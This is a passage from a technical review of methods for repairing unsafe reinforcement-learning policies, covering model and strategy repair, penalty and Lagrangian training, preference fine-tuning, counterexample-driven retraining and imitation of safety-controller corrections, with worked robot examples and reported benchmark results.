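They conclude that greedy repair is feasible for models with millions of states. This claim rests on the largest grid and on models of CROWDS, a protocol for anonymous communication. They applied greedy repair to six CROWDS models with up to 6.5 million states, but the final probability was still above the bound in all six. In the largest, it was 0.332 against a bound of 0.323. The largest model in their tables that met its bound was the 512 grid, with about 262,000 states.

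Pathak and colleagues report the risk and the number of changed transitions in their tests, but not how often the repaired robot still reaches its target. The algorithm doesn't reward progress towards the target, so it may make the robot more likely to go to a safe corner instead of the target. Keeping the change to the policy small makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Adding and removing transitions

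Both methods keep the structure of the chain fixed. A transition with probability 0 must stay at 0, and every other transition must keep a probability above 0. The two-route robot can cut its use of the short route to one run in a million, but it cannot stop using the route entirely, so its risk never reaches 0. It also cannot start using a third route that the trained policy never takes. If a policy always chooses the same action in some state, the methods usually cannot adjust anything there, because any alternative would add a transition.

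The restriction makes the calculation easier because the repair never changes which states can lead to harm. *Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019) notes that when the structure is fixed, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a parametric chain reaches a given state with probability 0 or 1. If transitions may appear and disappear, the problem becomes NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

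Češka and colleagues remove the restriction by having the engineer list a finite number of options for each part of the model that may change. For the robot, the options at the start could be the short route, the long route and the undiscovered third one. Ten decisions with three options each give 59,049 candidate chains, so checking them one by one soon becomes too slow.

One algorithm merges all the candidates into a single model in which the agent may switch between candidates during a run. Switching can only widen the range of possible risks. If the lowest risk in the merged model exceeds λ, no candidate is acceptable, and if the highest risk is within λ, all of them are. Otherwise the algorithm splits the candidates into smaller groups and repeats the check on each. The other algorithm tests a single candidate. If that candidate fails, the algorithm finds a part of the chain whose risk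 already exceeds λ and discards every candidate that contains the same part.

In one test, a robot had to reach a goal in a maze as quickly as possible without being able to tell exactly where it was. It had just over a million possible strategies. Češka and colleagues took seconds to find the four that came within 2 per cent of the best, whereas checking every strategy took several hours. However, their method only selects from a list, so it can replace one route with another but cannot find a probability such as 0.263 unless somebody has listed it. They leave combining the method with continuous adjustment to future work.

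### Models with choices that nobody controls

A model may also contain choices that have no known probability, such as those of another driver. The requirement then has to hold whatever the other driver does. *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Hahn and colleagues, 2013) studies this case and explains why a single formula for the risk may not exist. The other driver's most dangerous behaviour depends on the parameters, so different formulas can apply to different parameter values.

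Chen and colleagues therefore settle for approximate solutions. Their region-based method divides the parameter values into rectangles and tries to prove that all the values in a rectangle meet the requirement, or that none do. It keeps splitting the undecided rectangles until those left cover only a small share of the total. The lowest-cost corner of an acceptable rectangle gives an upper limit on the cost of the best repair, and the undecided rectangles give a lower limit. Chen and colleagues also tried three methods that search by random sampling, which give no lower limit.

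Chen and colleagues tested these methods on a virus spreading through a network of nine computers. They required the virus to need at least 20 attacks on average to infect the far corner, whichever neighbour it attacked next. Before the repair, it needed only 16. The repair could raise two detection probabilities, both initially 0.5, and aimed to keep the sum of the squared increases small. The region-based method took two minutes and raised the probabilities to about 0.599 and 0.603, which gave a sum of 0.0204. The best sampling method took four to six seconds and found repairs with sums between 0.0200 and 0.0204. The model had only 809 states and two parameters, and they thought their parametric analysis was unlikely to cope with large models.

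### Changing the fewest decisions

If a policy always chooses the same action in a given state, its repair distance can be the number of states in which its choice changes. *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games* (Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli, 2023) studies this version of the problem. A reachability game consists of positions connected by moves. The agent chooses the move in some positions and an opponent chooses in the rest. A strategy specifies one move for each of the agent's positions, and it wins if it leads to a target whatever the opponent does. The Strategy Repair problem is to find a winning strategy that differs from a given losing strategy in the fewest positions.

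The opponent can represent chance if only the possible outcomes matter, not their probabilities. Unsafe states can be modelled as dead ends, from which no move leads to the target, so a winning strategy avoids them and completes the task. In the two-route robot example, the opponent can always make the robot fall on the short route, so the only repair is to take the long one, which changes one decision.

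An algorithm can find a winning strategy in polynomial time, but Gaillard and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists within a given distance of the original strategy is NP-complete. They prove this by showing that Strategy Repair includes vertex cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete. The task in vertex cover is to choose the fewest towns on a given map such that every road has a chosen town on at least one end.

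This translates into a game in which the agent chooses, in every town, whether to go straight to the target or hand control to the opponent, who then moves along a road to a neighbouring town. The original strategy always hands over control, so the opponent can move back and forth along any road forever and the agent never arrives. To prevent this on a given road, the agent must change its decision in at least one of the two towns at its ends. The smallest repair therefore changes the decisions in the smallest set of towns that covers every road.

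Gaillard and colleagues give an exact algorithm, which can take exponential time, and a greedy one that runs in polynomial time. Both find the positions from which the current strategy already wins, then consider decisions that could lead directly into this winning region. The exact algorithm computes the total number of changes needed if such a decision is changed and if it is kept. The greedy algorithm changes the decision that turns the most other positions into winning ones. It always produces a winning strategy, but a shorter paper with the same title, by Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli (2024), leaves open how many unnecessary changes it might make in the worst case.

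In *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation* (2026), Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues shrink the game before solving it. Changing one decision often makes a whole group of positions winning, because the old strategy already led from all of them to the repaired position or to the winning region. The method merges each of the largest such groups into a single position to form the quotient game. They prove that a smallest repair of the quotient game translates back into a smallest repair of the original. If a repair changes decisions elsewhere in a group, changing the group's key decision instead works just as well and needs no more changes.

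On sparse random games with 3,000 positions, merging cut the exact algorithm's average time from 317 to 57 seconds. The gain was greater on games built from sparse vertex-cover problems. With 1,000 towns, the exact algorithm took 11 seconds with merging and usually failed to finish within 15 minutes without it. The greedy algorithm without merging took 86 seconds and made about 18 per cent more changes than necessary. However, when each pair of towns had a one-in-ten chance of being joined by a road, the exact algorithm could not handle more than 70 towns, even with merging.

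Repairs in the random games differ from a typical repair of a trained policy because Calamoneri and colleagues built the starting strategies to avoid moving directly to a target. In games with 1,000 positions, of which the agent controls about half, the smallest repair changed 238 decisions on average. A policy that performs well apart from a few faults would need far fewer changes, and the experiments don't show how much merging would help with such a policy.

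### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees apply to the model. Chen and colleagues point out that the probabilities in such models are often imprecise, and a minimal repair is especially sensitive to errors because it normally uses up the whole risk allowance. If the chance of a fall on each move of the short route is 0.12 instead of 0.1, the route's risk is 1 − 0.88² = 0.226. The repaired robot, which takes this route with probability 0.263, then has a risk of 0.059, above its bound of 0.05.

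A simple remedy is to repair the policy for the highest plausible chance of a fall. If that chance could be as high as 0.15 per move, the short route's risk could be 0.2775, and the robot may take it with probability at most 0.05 / 0.2775 = 0.18. If the chance is really 0.1, repairing for 0.15 lowers the return from 4.58 to 4.40.

A more serious error is to misjudge which option is safer. Suppose the model omits an icy patch on the long route, and the route's true risk is 0.25. The original policy then has a risk of 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.196. The repaired policy has a risk of 0.263 × 0.19 + 0.737 × 0.25 = 0.234, so the repair has made the robot less safe.

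This mistake is easy to make when the model comes from the policy's own logs. The trained robot takes the long route in one run out of ten, so a log of 100 runs contains about ten examples of it. Even if the true risk of a fall on that route is 0.25, there is a 6 per cent chance that none of the ten runs ends in one. The estimates are least reliable for actions the original policy rarely took, and a repair may rely heavily on those actions.

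Strategy Repair uses no probabilities, so errors in them don't affect it, but it still fails if the model omits a possible outcome. Gaillard and colleagues present repair partly as a way to respond when reality departs from the model or the goal changes, since one can correct the model and repair the strategy again. In their experiments with small changes to the goal, repaired strategies stayed considerably closer to the original than strategies computed from scratch.

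## Can further training remove the unsafe behaviour?

An engineer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can still train the policy further in a simulator. More training on the old reward is unlikely to help, since that reward produced the unsafe behaviour. The engineer has to penalise the agent for harm, start its episodes in the situations where it behaves unsafely, or do both.

### A fixed penalty

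The simplest change subtracts a penalty p from the return whenever a run enters an unsafe state. If the two-route robot takes the short route with probability x, its average return is 4 + 2.2x and its risk is 0.19x. With the penalty, training maximises

4 + 2.2x − 0.19px = 4 + (2.2 − 0.19p)x

This is a straight line in x, so its maximum lies at one end. The line rises if p is below 2.2 / 0.19, or about 11.58, and the robot should then always take the short route. Above that value the line falls, and the robot should always take the long route. At exactly that value the line is flat, so every mixture of the routes is equally good, and the penalty does not favour x = 0.263, the mixture with the highest return that meets the bound of 0.05.

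*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) derives a similar threshold for a more general class of problems, again by dividing a difference in return by a term from the constraint. Above the threshold, every optimal policy of the penalised problem meets the constraint, but it need not be the best policy that does so. With a penalty of 12, the robot earns 4, although it could earn 4.58 and still meet the constraint. In some tasks, no choice of penalty helps. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy.

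Outside toy examples, nobody knows the threshold in advance, and it varies widely between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest weight at which the agents kept more than 75 per cent of their unpenalised return was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

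### A limit on the risk

Constrained training lets the algorithm find the penalty. The aim is to maximise the average return J(π) subject to risk(π) ≤ λ. Write μ for the penalty, known as the Lagrange multiplier, and charge it only on the amount by which the risk exceeds the bound:

L(π, μ) = J(π) − μ · (risk(π) − λ), with μ ≥ 0

We can see why this captures the constraint by imagining an opponent who sees the policy and then picks μ to make L as small as possible. If the risk exceeds λ, the opponent can push L down without limit by raising μ. If the risk is below λ, the opponent's best choice is μ = 0, which leaves just the return. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those that meet the bound.

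Training reverses the order by improving the policy with μ held fixed and then adjusting μ. While μ is fixed, μλ is a constant, so the task is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of μ per fall. For the robot, L is 6.2 − 0.14μ on the short route and 4 + 0.05μ on the long one. The larger of these two values is smallest where they cross, at μ = 11.58, where both equal 4.58. That is also the best return within the bound, so reversing the order gives the same value in this example. This μ is also the rate at which the attainable return rises as λ is relaxed, so raising λ from 0.05 to 0.06 would add about 0.01 × 11.58 = 0.116.

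The rule for adjusting μ follows from the derivative of L with respect to μ, which is λ − risk(π). To make L smaller, the algorithm moves μ in the opposite direction, with a step size η:

μ ← max(0, μ + η · (risk(π) − λ))

The penalty grows while the policy is too risky and shrinks once it is safer than required. Most implementations replace the risk with an expected cost and λ with a budget.

Suppose η is 10 and the robot learns the best response to each new penalty. Starting from μ = 0, it takes the short route. Its risk is 0.14 above the bound, so μ rises by 1.4 per round. After nine rounds μ is 12.6 and the robot switches to the long route. Its risk is now 0.05 below the bound, so μ falls by 0.5 per round, and three rounds later the robot switches back. The robot keeps alternating between the routes. Over many rounds it uses the short route 26.3 per cent of the time, which is the right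 mixture, but each individual policy has a risk of either 0.19 or 0. An engineer who stops training while the robot is using the short route will deploy the unsafe policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this switching. They let the policy observe the multiplier and keep updating the multiplier while the policy runs, so that the policy switches between behaviours in the right proportions over time.

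Others try to damp the swings. The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it reacts late and then overshoots. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add one term that responds to the present violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. The first term raises the penalty on the robot as soon as it uses the short route more often, which pulls it back towards the mixture. Stooke and colleagues report better results on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with costs for unsafe behaviour. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning.

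The same comparison shows that an average cost is a poor guide to single runs. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the damped method had an average cost of 13.72, but one run in ten had a cost of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more.

Requiring zero risk causes a different problem. The risk can never be below 0, so the multiplier can rise but never fall, and each accident during training makes the agent permanently more cautious. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) avoid this by requiring each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible in a small step. The rest of the step can go towards increasing reward. They prove that, when the number of states is finite, an idealised version of the method reaches zero cost and the highest reward possible at zero cost.

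### Deriving the new reward from a rule

Instead of pricing a violation, an engineer can start from a logical rule, such as "never collide", and look for a reward that respects it. Ghosh, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, call this reward repair. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of each state, which an algorithm has inferred from an expert's demonstrations. Under this reward, each possible run has a probability P(run) that grows with its total reward. For a single rule, the repair changes these probabilities to

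Q(run) = P(run) · exp(−w · v) / Z

where v is 0 if the run obeys the rule and 1 if it breaks it, w is the importance of the rule, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As w grows, the runs that break the rule disappear, and the others keep their relative proportions. The last step fits new feature weights to the changed probabilities.

This can fail when accidents depend partly on luck. In the two-route example, 17.1 per cent of the trained robot's runs end in a fall, 72.9 per cent succeed on the short route and 10 per cent take the long one. If we delete the falls, 72.9 / 82.9 = 88 per cent of the remaining runs take the short route. A robot that chose its routes in these proportions would still fall in 16.7 per cent of runs, because it cannot take the short route only when it will not fall.

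Ghosh and colleagues tested reward repair on a car that must overtake a van. The inferred reward weighted the lane at 0.38, the distance from the nearest unsafe state at 0.29 and reaching the target at 1.21. Under the best policy for this reward, the car drove straight on from the cell behind the van and hit the van. The researchers looked for the smallest change to the weights that made changing lane in that cell more valuable than driving straight on. The repair raised the weight on distance from 0.29 to 0.39, and under the new best policy the car changed lane there.

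The case study is a weak test of the general method. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the decisive inequality by hand for one cell, so they did not need to reweight any runs. In the policies they list, the car also moves to the left lane at the start, both before and after the repair, so it apparently never reaches the cell where the decision changed.

Their other two repairs change the engineer's model of the task. Model repair adjusts the transition probabilities, using the risk formulas from the previous section, and data repair drops training examples until the model learned from the rest satisfies the requirement. They tried both on a 3 × 3 network of wireless sensors that had to pass a message from one corner to the other. With a limit of 40 forwarding attempts, model repair worked by lowering two probabilities of ignoring a message, by 0.045 and 0.04. With a limit of 19, it found no solution,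 so they turned to data repair.

In the original data, 40 per cent of attempts to forward a message succeeded. The data repair gave the failures so little weight that the estimated success rate rose to more than 99.99 per cent. The new model met the limit of 19, but the sensors had not changed. The repair makes sense only if the records of failure were wrong; if they were accurate, it obscured the evidence that the network was too slow.

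### Learning from preferred runs

Further training does not need a simulator if somebody has recorded suitable runs. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a policy on 100 preferred runs with low cost and high reward, and 20 dispreferred runs with high cost. A person may find it easier to say which of two drives was safer than to give each a numerical cost.

PREFINE adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. For each state s in a preferred run, the recorded action is the better one, a⁺, and the present policy supplies an alternative, a⁻. In a dispreferred run, the recorded action is a⁻ and the policy supplies a⁺. Training then compares the policy π′ with a frozen copy of the original, π:

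Δ = log [π′(a⁺ | s) / π(a⁺ | s)] − log [π′(a⁻ | s) / π(a⁻ | s)]

The loss for each pair is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β controls how strongly Δ affects the loss. At the start, π′ equals π, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of a⁺ from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of a⁻ from 0.6 to 0.4, Δ becomes 0.81 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.37. For preferred runs, the objective also includes an imitation term, −w · log π′(a⁺ | s), which rewards the policy for copying the recorded action.

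The imitation term matters because Δ depends only on how the probabilities of a⁺ and a⁻ change relative to each other. If the policy halves both and gives the freed probability to a third action, Δ stays the same, even if that action is useless. When Verma and colleagues removed the term, the cost fell further than with the full method, but the return collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps.

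The pairs are also noisy, since an action sampled from the policy may be safer than the recorded action that training treats as better. In HalfCheetah, a running-robot task, about 70 per cent of the pairs had contradictory safety labels early in training and about 62 per cent did later. These shares rose to about 90 and 75 per cent when the alternative actions were taken from the recorded data where possible.

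Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on 12 simulated tasks, seven from Safety Gym and five from a similar collection called Bullet Gym. The table gives half of their results. A cost of 1 or less is within the limit. The original policies mostly score just under 1 on the reward scale.

| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
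| Walker2dVelocity | 0.93 | 0.75 | 9.81 | 0.03 |
| PointGoal | 0.64 | 0.40 | 2.82 | 0.24 |
| CarRun | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| BallRun | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |

Verma and colleagues report that PREFINE cut constraint violations and catastrophic failures by over 60 per cent. They report even larger reductions in average cost, between 73 and almost 100 per cent, and the cost ended within the limit on every task except CarCircle. However, the reward averaged over the 12 tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.65, a loss of about a quarter, which makes their claim that the policies kept their original performance harder to accept. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, for example where the original policy earned its reward by breaking a speed limit.

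The PREFINE paper compares its method with four others: copying the preferred runs, preference learning without the imitation term, SafeDICE (which imitates the overall pattern of safe runs) and CPQ (which learns the value of actions and penalises unsafe ones). PREFINE earned the most reward within the cost limit on most tasks. On CarCircle, however, SafeDICE earned a higher reward (0.62) with an acceptable cost (0.91). On BallCircle, copying the preferred runs did about as well as PREFINE.

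All the original policies had learned by copying high-reward recordings, so the experiments do not show how well PREFINE works on a policy that learned by trial and error. Like any method that imitates corrected runs, PREFINE also needs safe and successful runs to train the policy on.

### More practice where the policy fails

If a policy fails in one episode out of a thousand, ordinary training offers few chances to learn from the failure. A simulator that can start from any state allows many more. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025) record the state just before each violation and define a small region around it by turning each measurement, such as the distance to an obstacle, into a narrow range. They merge similar regions, then start each new episode in one of them with probability ε and in an ordinary state otherwise. They reduce ε as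 training goes on.

Agents were trained from scratch on four tasks, with 50 runs per method. Two tasks limited a robot's running speed, one required keeping a power grid from overloading, and one required steering a robot around obstacles. The table gives the share of training steps at which agents violated their constraint when trained with Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO.

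| Task | PPO | PPO with ε-retrain | TRPO | TRPO with ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Power grid | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Navigation | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The extra practice helped greatly on the running tasks and slightly on navigation, but it increased violations on the power grid. All the methods were within their limits by the end of training. On the running tasks, the agents without ε-retrain finished with higher returns, perhaps because breaking the limit early let them explore more.

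For navigation, Marzari and colleagues also used a verifier to compute what share of each of three dangerous regions would still lead to a collision. For PPO without a constraint, ε-retrain lowered this share from 0.59 to 0.22 per cent in the worst region. For TRPO, the share rose from 0.8 to 1 per cent. They prove that the new starting states preserve a known lower bound on how much each update improves the policy. However, the bound concerns the return, not safety, and they note that it does not hold for most practical algorithms.

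For a policy like the speeding car's, the state just before a violation is too late to start training from. Training from there may teach the agent that the state is bad, but not directly what to do instead.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts some training episodes earlier on the path to a violation. The policies are decision trees, which choose an action by comparing measurements with fixed thresholds. A verifier follows whole sets of states through the policy and the known dynamics, and stops at the first step where some set contains a violation. It then traces the violating part of that set back through the actions that led there. Half of the new training episodes start in the resulting regions, and the other half start normally. After 100,000 training steps, the verifier checks the new policy, and *VESPA* discards it if it does worse than the old one.

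They tested this on CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, and on a version of mountain car. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with only normal starting states.

| | Before | Normal starts | Counterexample starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | At least 85.2 | At least 92.7 |
| CartPole: average return, out of 500 | 496 | 477 | 423 |
| Mountain car: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
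| Mountain car: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

The counterexamples sped up the repair on CartPole, where two rounds with them achieved as much as ten without. But much of the improvement also appeared without them, which suggests that further training and a strict check on each new policy account for a large part of the benefit. Both versions on CartPole also included a penalty of 100 for reaching an unsafe state.

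The verifier did not prove any CartPole policy safe for the goal of 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, it ran out of memory before reaching that goal, so those policies may be safe for more steps than it proved. On mountain car, "safe" means the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position, so the result does not show whether the policy avoids harmful states.

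### Is it cheaper than starting again?

On CartPole, König and colleagues used 50 million steps to train each original policy and at most 1.1 million to repair it, or about 2 per cent as many. On mountain car, the original training took one million steps and a repair averaged about 250,000, or about a quarter as many. These figures exclude verification, which typically took three minutes per check on CartPole and 23 seconds on mountain car.

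Verma and colleagues report that PREFINE took about 1.5 hours on one task, Walker2dVelocity, while SafeDICE and CPQ each took more than 10. This is evidence that PREFINE is faster than two more complicated methods that learn from the same recordings, but it does not show how long the original policy took to train or how long a simpler method would have needed.

Neither experiment trains a new policy from scratch with the safety requirement in place, stopping when it is as safe and as useful as the repaired one, so neither shows whether fine-tuning needs less training than starting again. The original CartPole policies were trained for 50 million steps, which may be far more than a new policy would need. Fine-tuning probably needs less training when the original training was long and the fault is small, but if most of the policy's reward came from unsafe behaviour, little of the policy may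 be worth keeping.

### Lost skills and missing guarantees

Fine-tuning changes weights or thresholds that many decisions share, and it preserves a skill only if the new training still exercises or rewards it. In CartPole, for example, König and colleagues ended each fine-tuning episode by step 200 but measured the return over 500 steps. They suggest that the average return fell from 496 to 423 because the policy no longer practised the later part of the task. Half of the repaired policies still scored 492 or more, so the low average comes from large losses in a minority of runs. Mixing in ordinary starting states and adding an imitation term both reduce this kind of forgetting, but neither rules it out.

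A good training result also does not prove that the policy is safe, because training and testing both rely on samples, which can easily miss a rare failure. König and colleagues found a CartPole policy with a near-perfect return that failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 random starts would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of including such a failure. Lagrangian methods have the same weakness because they adjust the penalty using an estimate of the cost, so they may stop while the true cost is above the limit.

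The proofs in *VESPA* come from the verifier and hold only for the dynamics it assumes and the number of steps it covers. Without such a check, or certified limits on each update like those in *SafeAdapt* (2026), the engineer knows only that the policy behaved well in the sampled runs.

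## Can a policy learn from corrections of its unsafe runs?

Repair by imitation gives the policy a better decision to copy, whereas a penalty makes the bad decision less attractive and leaves the agent to find a better one by trial and error. Someone finds an unsafe run, obtains a safe continuation from a point before the harm became unavoidable, and trains the policy to reproduce the actions in that continuation. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the corrective action as the target.

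The safe continuation for the speeding car has to start in the state where the car accelerated, because the crash is unavoidable one step later.

### Corrections where the policy actually goes

A recording of an expert doing the task well can supply corrections, but only for the states that the expert reaches. Suppose the expert always starts braking 20 cells from the wall. A policy that imitates the expert imperfectly may brake late and be moving at speed 5 with 12 cells left. Braking would still work, since it takes 10 cells, but no recording covers this state, so the policy's action is close to a guess.

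Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how such errors add up. Let ε be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert, averaged over the expert's states, and let a run last T steps that cost at most 1 each. The expected total cost J then satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

T is squared because a single error can lead the policy into unfamiliar states, where it keeps making errors until the run ends. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a policy that never recovers from its first error makes about 4.9 errors per run on average, compared with 0.1 for a policy that recovers immediately.

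The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's answers on the learner's own runs. It runs the current policy, asks the expert what to do in each state the policy visited, adds the answers to all the earlier ones, and trains the next policy on the whole collection. If ε is measured on the policy's own states, the bound becomes

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

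where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, u is small. But when the speeding car accelerates, not even an expert can prevent the crash. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the first one. The theory therefore promises least for irreversible mistakes, which are often the ones that a safety repair has to remove.

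In a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, Ross and colleagues found that training a policy on more of a human expert's laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the policy never fell off after 15 rounds of training, each of which added one lap of data. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where Mario has to jump over obstacles and gaps, a policy trained only on the expert's runs often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further away and never showed how to get free.

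More recent work with physical robots supports the same conclusion. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement*, Rui, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a robot attempt a task until a detector predicted failure, then handed control to a separately trained skill, such as grasping, to try to rescue the attempt. They compared training on these rescues with training on the same duration of new human demonstrations of the whole task. On a drink-making task, policies trained on rescues completed 71 per cent of the work on average, against 46 per cent for those trained on demonstrations. On a sweeping task, the figures were 84 and 63 per cent. The differences on two other tasks were small. They ran each method only once per task, and the failures were mostly dropped or misplaced objects, not safety violations.

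### Learning from a safety controller

Zhou and colleagues obtain corrections from a safety controller that plans with a model of the system. At each step, the controller simulates the policy for the next T steps. If the simulation is safe, the controller keeps the policy's action. Otherwise, it checks whether any sequence of later actions could still keep the system safe after the policy's action. If none could, it looks for a safe sequence that starts with a different action and carries out that action instead.

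The controller has to look far enough ahead. If the acceleration counts as the first step, the speeding car hits the wall on the sixth. A controller that looks only five steps ahead would therefore allow the acceleration, and one step later it would find no safe sequence.

Zhou and colleagues describe a method they call naive repair, which uses the interventions as training data. They run the policy and controller together, record each state and the action finally taken, and train the policy on all the runs collected so far. They repeat this until the controller no longer intervenes. As in DAgger, the data come from situations that the policy gets into. The controller's interventions also shape the runs at first, but as interventions become rarer, the recorded states approach those that the policy reaches alone.

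The paper's formal definition of policy repair appears to contain a sign error. It minimises the average of an indicator that equals 1 when the controller leaves the policy's action unchanged and 0 when the controller overrides it. A policy overridden in 1 per cent of states scores 0.99, and one overridden everywhere scores 0, so the formula selects the policy that needs the most intervention. The accompanying text gives the opposite aim, that the controller should rarely intervene. Replacing "equal" with "not equal" in the indicator fixes the formula. The mistake does not affect the experiments, because the algorithm correctly stops when there are no more interventions, and the definition of the minimally deviating repair states the condition correctly.

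Naive repair also copies the controller's caution. Zhou and colleagues assume that the original policy was optimal for its task and bound the extra cost of letting the controller intervene in a run of H steps:

extra cost ≤ ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

Here ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run. Their bound on the extra cost grows with the square of H, but the extra cost itself cannot, although they conclude that it can. They scale the cost of each step to lie between 0 and 1, so a run can cost at most H more than before, and a run without interventions costs nothing extra. The first term, ε₁H, is therefore a valid bound by itself. The practical concern remains, since even a perfect copy of an overcautious controller would be overcautious.

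The second algorithm is designed to recover the lost performance. It starts with the safe runs that naive repair produced and shifts their states and actions slightly to bring the actions closer to what the original policy would have done. The shifted runs must stay safe and consistent with the model. The algorithm trains the policy on them, applies naive repair again in case the controller has started intervening again, and repeats the cycle until the policy stops getting closer to the original. It needs access to the policy's weights, but not to the original training data or reward.

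Zhou and colleagues first tried both algorithms on mountain car, with the added requirement that the car reach the top at a speed of at most 0.02. The original policy averaged 83.8 steps but arrived too fast. The naively repaired policy averaged 89.3 steps and the minimally deviating one 84.9, so the second algorithm avoided most of the slowdown. The controller did not intervene in any run of the minimally deviating policy.

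The other test used a driving simulator. A policy trained on recordings of a person driving at 8 metres per second had to cross a frictionless patch of road on a roundabout. If the car left its lane, it had to return within five seconds. The original policy skidded out of its lane and failed to return in time, while the other three versions in the table met the requirement.

| Policy on the slippery road | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
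|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimally deviating repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

The repaired policies also chose actions much faster than the controller. The car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. The policy network took 0.0003 seconds to choose one, while the controller took 0.39 seconds to solve its planning problem.

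When Zhou and colleagues removed the slippery patch, the naively repaired policy still steered inwards where the patch had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary. This was a regression, since the original policy had handled the dry roundabout well. The minimally deviating policy stayed in its lane. The test used only one patch on one roundabout, so it does not show whether either policy learned to handle skids in general.

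Neither algorithm proves that the repaired policy is safe. On mountain car, each round used 20 runs, and naive repair stopped when the controller did not intervene in any of them. A policy that still required intervention in 5 per cent of its runs would pass this check 36 per cent of the time.

### Searching for corrections

When no model is available for planning, a search in a simulator can find safe continuations. Tappler and colleagues first search for a single run that completes the task, called the reference run. In *Super Mario Bros.*, their search tries moving right and jumping. When Mario dies, it backs up to an earlier point and tries something else. The points it backed up to mark dangerous situations, because some continuations from there failed and at least one succeeded.

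Each of these situations becomes a test. The simulator replays the reference run up to that point, and the policy then takes over for a fixed number of steps. The policy fails the test if it enters an unsafe state. Tappler and colleagues replace 1 per cent of the policy's actions with random ones, to check that it stays safe despite small mistakes.

The corrections come from fuzz testing. A genetic algorithm starts with the reference run and changes, removes, inserts and recombines actions over 50 generations of 100 runs each. It favours runs that earn a high return or reach new states, and it saves the successful ones. The search took between 50 minutes and two hours per level. For the repair, Tappler and colleagues select the parts of the saved runs that pass close to the failed tests.

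Retraining mixes these corrections with the policy's own experience. The share of corrections rises gradually from zero to half, because a sudden change in the training data could disrupt what the policy already does well. One part of the loss makes the demonstrated action score higher than the alternatives, and the rest is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The policy then trains for 5,000 episodes before the tests start again.

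Tappler and colleagues repaired one policy on each of two levels, five times per level. They compared the results with training the same policy for another 15,000 episodes, which is the total that two rounds of repair used, including fuzz testing.

On Level 3, extra training improved neither safety nor return. The first repair brought the share of failed tests close to zero, but the return stayed low because the policy now failed at a point that no test covered. A policy can therefore pass every test and still fail, because each test starts from the reference run and not from wherever the policy goes by itself. For the second repair, Tappler and colleagues added corrections near that point and gave imitation more weight, which raised the return considerably and kept the failure rate low.

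On Level 4, the original policy already earned a high return, and extra training sometimes made it less safe. The first repair also made the policy less safe, since it removed most of the original failures but caused others elsewhere. The second repair used both the old and new failures and fixed most of them, though one of the 16 tests still failed in three of the five repaired policies.

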